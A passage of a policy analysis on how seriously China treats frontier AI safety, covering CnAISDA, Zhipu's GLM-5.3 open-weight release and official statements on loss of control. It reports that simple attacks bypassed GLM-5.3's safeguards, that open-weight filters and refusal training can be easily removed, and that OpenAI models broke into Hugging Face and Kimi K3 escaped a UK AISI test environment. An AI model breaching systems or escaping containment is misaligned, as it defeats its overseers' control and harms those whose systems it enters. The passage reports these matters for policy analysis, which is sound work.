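The record on the Seoul commitments is stronger evidence. Some Chinese companies had also signed them, and Guest and his co-authors found that none of these companies had fulfilled them as of October 2025. Compliance elsewhere was patchy, so the problem was not limited to China. But the record is a good reason not to count a Chinese company's signature as a safety measure until the company acts on it.

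### GLM-5.3 and the problem of open models

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, announced a model called GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld its weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a model on their own computers. The company said that the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and needed more hardening before it released the weights. It published them on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). By Zhipu's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for the previous version.

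*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay an open release. Z.ai described three safeguards: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so they have an interest in this comparison. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which supports Anthropic's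 view of the model's abilities but not necessarily of its safeguards.

Guidance on releasing open models, which Z.ai published with Concordia AI in November 2026, helps explain the weakness. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that anyone who has the weights can trivially disable add-on filters, and that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's training to refuse. So anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could disable two of its three layers, which were filters, and could undo the third, its training to refuse, with little data.

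The guidance sensibly concludes from this that developers should judge an open model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make from it, and should set the limits lower than for a closed model. Developers can release green-zone models in full. They should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, for example by giving vetted researchers access first, and suspend the release of red-zone models. The acceptable level of risk also depends on how well society can defend itself, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

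Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release because security partners evaluated it before the public got the weights. This gave defenders some warning but did not make the released model safe. The example also deserves some scepticism because it comes from one of the document's own publishers.

They also leave loss of control out of their list of risks, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is debatable because, as they argue themselves, nobody can recall an open model, and that would matter a great deal if a model turned out to be hard to control. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's general framework sets red lines for loss of control, but many of its safeguards assume that the developer can still restrict access to the model or withdraw it.

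## China's AI safety association and how serious the authors think China is

Several of CnAISDA's member institutions test Chinese models, though the association itself does not. Its leaders launched it in February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Guest and his co-authors use the association to gauge how much influence China's safety-minded experts have.

### A network with no staff

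Eight institutions founded CnAISDA, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). They are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Tsinghua is the hub and provides the association's address and phone number.

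CCID is an unusual member because it has little to do with AI. It sits under the industry ministry, coordinates bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association and offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration or represent industrial development among members who care more about safety.

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote at the time of the launch that CnAISDA had government support, but she did not name a ministry. Singer and colleagues guessed that it was the National Development and Reform Commission. An official of the commission later publicly confirmed the government's backing, according to AI Frontiers. The authors still called the relationship ambiguous in October 2025. CnAISDA then had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The British institute, by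 comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

The association's website is only in English, which makes sense for an organisation whose main job is to speak for China abroad. It may also have tailored its name to its audience, since "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Mandarin.

In Paris, CnAISDA presented an initiative with six proposals. These included making the United Nations the central forum for AI governance, with the world's AI safety institutes playing an active part. Others were joint work against terrorist use of AI, international expert panels on AI risk, and help for developing countries.

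The English text is slightly stronger than the Mandarin one. It calls for scientists and governments to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Mandarin text calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds, which an assessor would need to test a model. Still, both texts mention catastrophic and existential risks, so CnAISDA did not add those words only for foreigners.

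Another proposal was that countries should be able to stop the distribution and operation of dangerous models. This is hard to reconcile with Fu's defence of open-source models in the *South China Morning Post* the same month, since nobody can recall an open-source model after its release. She conceded that open-source models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems.

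### Why a network suited the party

Singer and colleagues argue that a network meant the government did not have to "pick winners" among the institutions that competed in 2024 to become China's AISI. Each institution kept its independence and gained some standing abroad. The party also kept its options open, because it did not give any one body authority over frontier AI or impose new tests on Chinese developers. Canada, France and India had already built their institutes from existing organisations, so the design did not look strange to foreigners.

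This is an inference from the outcome, but the rival bids support it. A drawback of the arrangement is that CnAISDA has no staff to test a dangerous model, and no member has to do it on CnAISDA's behalf.

### How the idea reached China

Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic risk since at least the late 2010s. The concern appeared in policy in 2021, when an advisory body to the science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times.

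In May 2023, Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, some of China's best-known AI scientists signed a letter with Western colleagues at the first International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting, in Oxford.

A month later the British government held its AI summit at Bletchley Park and invited China, despite considerable controversy in Britain. China signed the summit's declaration, which recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Chinese scientists and officials also saw Britain and the United States announce the first AISIs. Singer and colleagues see this as the turning point because it gave well-connected Chinese experts something specific to copy.

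Four of those experts stand out in their account:

- Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. He is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues.
- Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He chaired the body that wrote the 2021 norms and signed two of the first three statements from the dialogues.
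- Fu Ying led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019. She became CnAISDA's main public voice, although its website did not list her at first.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 extinction statement and has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risk. He also advised on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the British government commissioned after Bletchley.

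Chinese interest in a national AISI became visible in June 2024, when several Chinese speakers at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea. The Third Plenum called for a supervision system in July, and the rumours and rival bids followed. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", an exact translation of CnAISDA's Mandarin name. Somebody had apparently settled on the name, and probably the network form, five months before the launch.

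Singer and colleagues give most of the credit to these policy entrepreneurs. A less flattering explanation is that Beijing would have wanted a counterpart to any group that Western governments were forming without it. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) pointed out that the other institutes had organised an international network that initially left China out. The two explanations are compatible, and Singer and colleagues accept much of the second.

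### The authors' judgement

Across the Carnegie paper and the AI Frontiers article, Singer, Elmgren and Guest make four claims:

- Some leading Chinese experts sincerely worry about catastrophic risk.
- The government probably backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a place in global discussions.
- Safety ranks below economic growth and AI development.
- Little substantive action has followed.

The evidence of sincerity is good, at least for the people named. Yao has given his warnings in China as well as abroad. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng signed the extinction statement before any AISI existed, so he had no institute to gain by signing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that he was still giving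 warnings in April 2026, when he said on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. But the views of four prominent people are little evidence of what Chinese experts in general think, and Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA as representing a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

The claim about the government's motives is harder to establish. The Carnegie paper says in its executive summary that state backing "likely stems primarily" from a wish for global participation, but says less confidently in its introduction that it "may stem in large part" from that wish. The best evidence for the claim is that CnAISDA launched abroad, has an English website and has no domestic duties.

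Xi's remarks in April 2025, however, suggest that China is serious about AI safety. The Politburo, the party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI that month, only its second on the subject. According to the official summary, Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The session was for China's own leaders, so a desire to impress foreigners explains his remarks less well. Singer and colleagues took the remarks as a sign that regulation might follow and that CnAISDA's experts might be influencing the leadership.

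*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* adds that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. Its authors infer that Chinese officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. This inference goes too far, because an AI security incident could be a large data breach or a power grid failure, and officials can plan for an event without expecting it soon.

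The claim that China ranks growth above safety is the best supported of the four. DeepSeek's chief executive met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Regulators had already softened their 2023 rules on generative AI after the draft, and the final version gave development equal weight with safety. Even China's AI diplomacy increasingly promotes the spread of AI. Singer and colleagues say that motivation to address catastrophic risks may be limited in other countries too.

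Whether "little substantive action" is fair depends on what counts as action. Shanghai AI Lab, a founding member of CnAISDA, did real work in testing for dangerous capabilities. The authors call the tests a promising signal but warn against treating relative progress as a high absolute level of concern. Their caution is defensible, because a test reduces risk only if a developer changes something in response, and the authors knew of no Chinese signatory that had fulfilled the international pledges made in Seoul. Their verdict is also noticeably less positive than in June, when they called CnAISDA's creation a "pivotal moment".

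### Rival readings

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on how quickly official views can change. In 2024 he described Chinese thinking on AI safety as changing fast, and in 2026 he suggested why it might keep changing. He told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that people in American debates fit every new event into a story about artificial general intelligence, whereas China's leaders judge new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". They mostly see AI as a tool for improving many industries. On this view, either a frightening incident or a long period without one could change their minds.

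Singer and colleagues had similarly predicted that a major incident could quickly shift attention from innovation back to risk, and that such an incident might happen first in a Chinese laboratory. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 partly tested this prediction. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported.

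Attention did shift, though partly towards blaming the United States. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on the website of the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real danger. But Zhong called the Hugging Face break-in an example of what happens when American policy gives too little weight to safety, and rejected the idea of refusing to develop AI.

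The more favourable view rests on the number of signs that China takes AI safety seriously. Concordia AI (2025) listed several from a single quarter: one of China's top seven officials warned at Davos against unrestrained AI competition, leading institutions launched CnAISDA, 17 companies endorsed safety commitments, and high-level government plans mentioned AI safety. Concordia AI has worked closely with Shanghai AI Lab and Z.ai, so it knows the field well but also has a stake in it.

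MIRI, an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race for superintelligence, has compiled a longer list of official statements. The list shows that Chinese officials have been willing to talk since 2017, but not what they would give up in a negotiation. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China* disputes the common American assumption that China does not care about AI safety and will never slow down.

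Sceptics argue that the two countries may be using the same words for different things. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) holds that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ in fundamental ways. A September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is good evidence for this. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that Chen listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. Chen also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) concludes that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely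 see AI as powerful but governable.

Some sceptics on online forums claim that Chinese scientists repeat safety language mainly to get on with Western academics, just as they learn other conventions of Western journals. This does not explain why Yao said the same things in Shanghai. The charge of insincerity fits companies better. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can rely on American work on alignment and security.

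Singer and colleagues accept that much of China's concern came from abroad but do not think this makes it hollow. They cite the pledges that Chinese companies made at home in imitation of the Seoul commitments. They argue that ideas spread this way when they complement national interests, and that they may last longer than rules in a treaty. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that Chinese concern is borrowed, but a weaker one to the complaint that it is diplomatic, because a diplomatic gesture could also take the form of a copied pledge that nobody keeps.

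### The signs they said to watch

In June 2025 the authors wrote that the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July would be an early test of whether top leaders would engage with frontier safety and make concrete commitments. The result was mixed. CnAISDA held well-attended panels on topics such as technical verification (ways to check that a country is keeping an AI agreement), and companies renewed their pledges. Premier Li called for a global governance framework, but the World AI Cooperation Organization he proposed was mostly about spreading the technology.

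The authors wrote in October that a domestic testing role for CnAISDA would have been stronger evidence of the leadership's concern. CnAISDA still does not seem to have one. On 18 July 2026 it organised a closed-door meeting in Shanghai with more than 70 participants, including visitors from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Yao described his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated testing, and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and the erosion of human thinking as the main risks. A Shanghai AI Lab researcher presented a model for rating how mature an organisation's safety practices are. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University says that CnAISDA will "continue to advance research" on evaluation and help develop standards. But the work presented at the meeting came from CnAISDA's members, much as in 2025.

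The American visitors are notable because BAAI, a founding member of the association, is on a US trade list, which makes technical cooperation legally awkward. Singer and colleagues had expected other partners to be easier to find, and Singapore had already worked with BAAI on adversarial testing.

Zhipu (Z.ai) has gone furthest on company pledges. It was initially the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later in Paris. In 2026 it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds. Its guidance on open models includes the kind of risk thresholds that signatories promised, but the guidance is for developers in general, so it does not show that Zhipu has kept its own promise.

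### What 2026 adds

The authors made their joint judgement in October 2025, before any of this happened. In April 2026, Elmgren travelled to Shanghai and Beijing with two Americans from other policy groups to talk about loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) reported that they had found a basis for structured dialogue. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they went there to argue for such a dialogue and mention no commitments from their Chinese counterparts.

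Chinese regulators had become more specific by then. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The guidelines are closer to substantive action than anything CnAISDA has done. Their effect will depend on enforcement, which a 2025 report on AI safety in China, quoted in *Local detours on a narrow path*, called "selective and uneven".

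The 2026 World AI Conference gave the subject more political weight than the previous one. Xi gave the keynote himself on 17 July and called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control". At the same conference, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that Xi also promised 5,000 training places in AI over five years. Both developments fit the authors' account, because the leadership talked more seriously about losing control of AI, but its largest new institution was again a diplomatic one.

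In September Chen, the security minister, called for China to swiftly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). So more than two years after the Third Plenum, a senior minister apparently did not think China had such a system. Beijing also rejected American calls to slow AI development.

The starkest official language appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November, in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan. Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qing presented this danger as more alarming than deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons.

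According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the key term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

Qing's proposals were also much milder than the essay's description of the danger. Qing did not call for a slowdown. Qing wanted countries to build trust through less sensitive projects first, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and blamed unnamed countries' export controls for damaging cooperation on joint risk assessment. To keep AI under human control, Qing proposed laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi had used almost the same list in July, and most of it goes back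 to the Politburo session of April 2025, 19 months before the essay, when the danger was described in far less alarming terms.

Four days after the essay appeared, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI at their meeting in Shenzhen. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.
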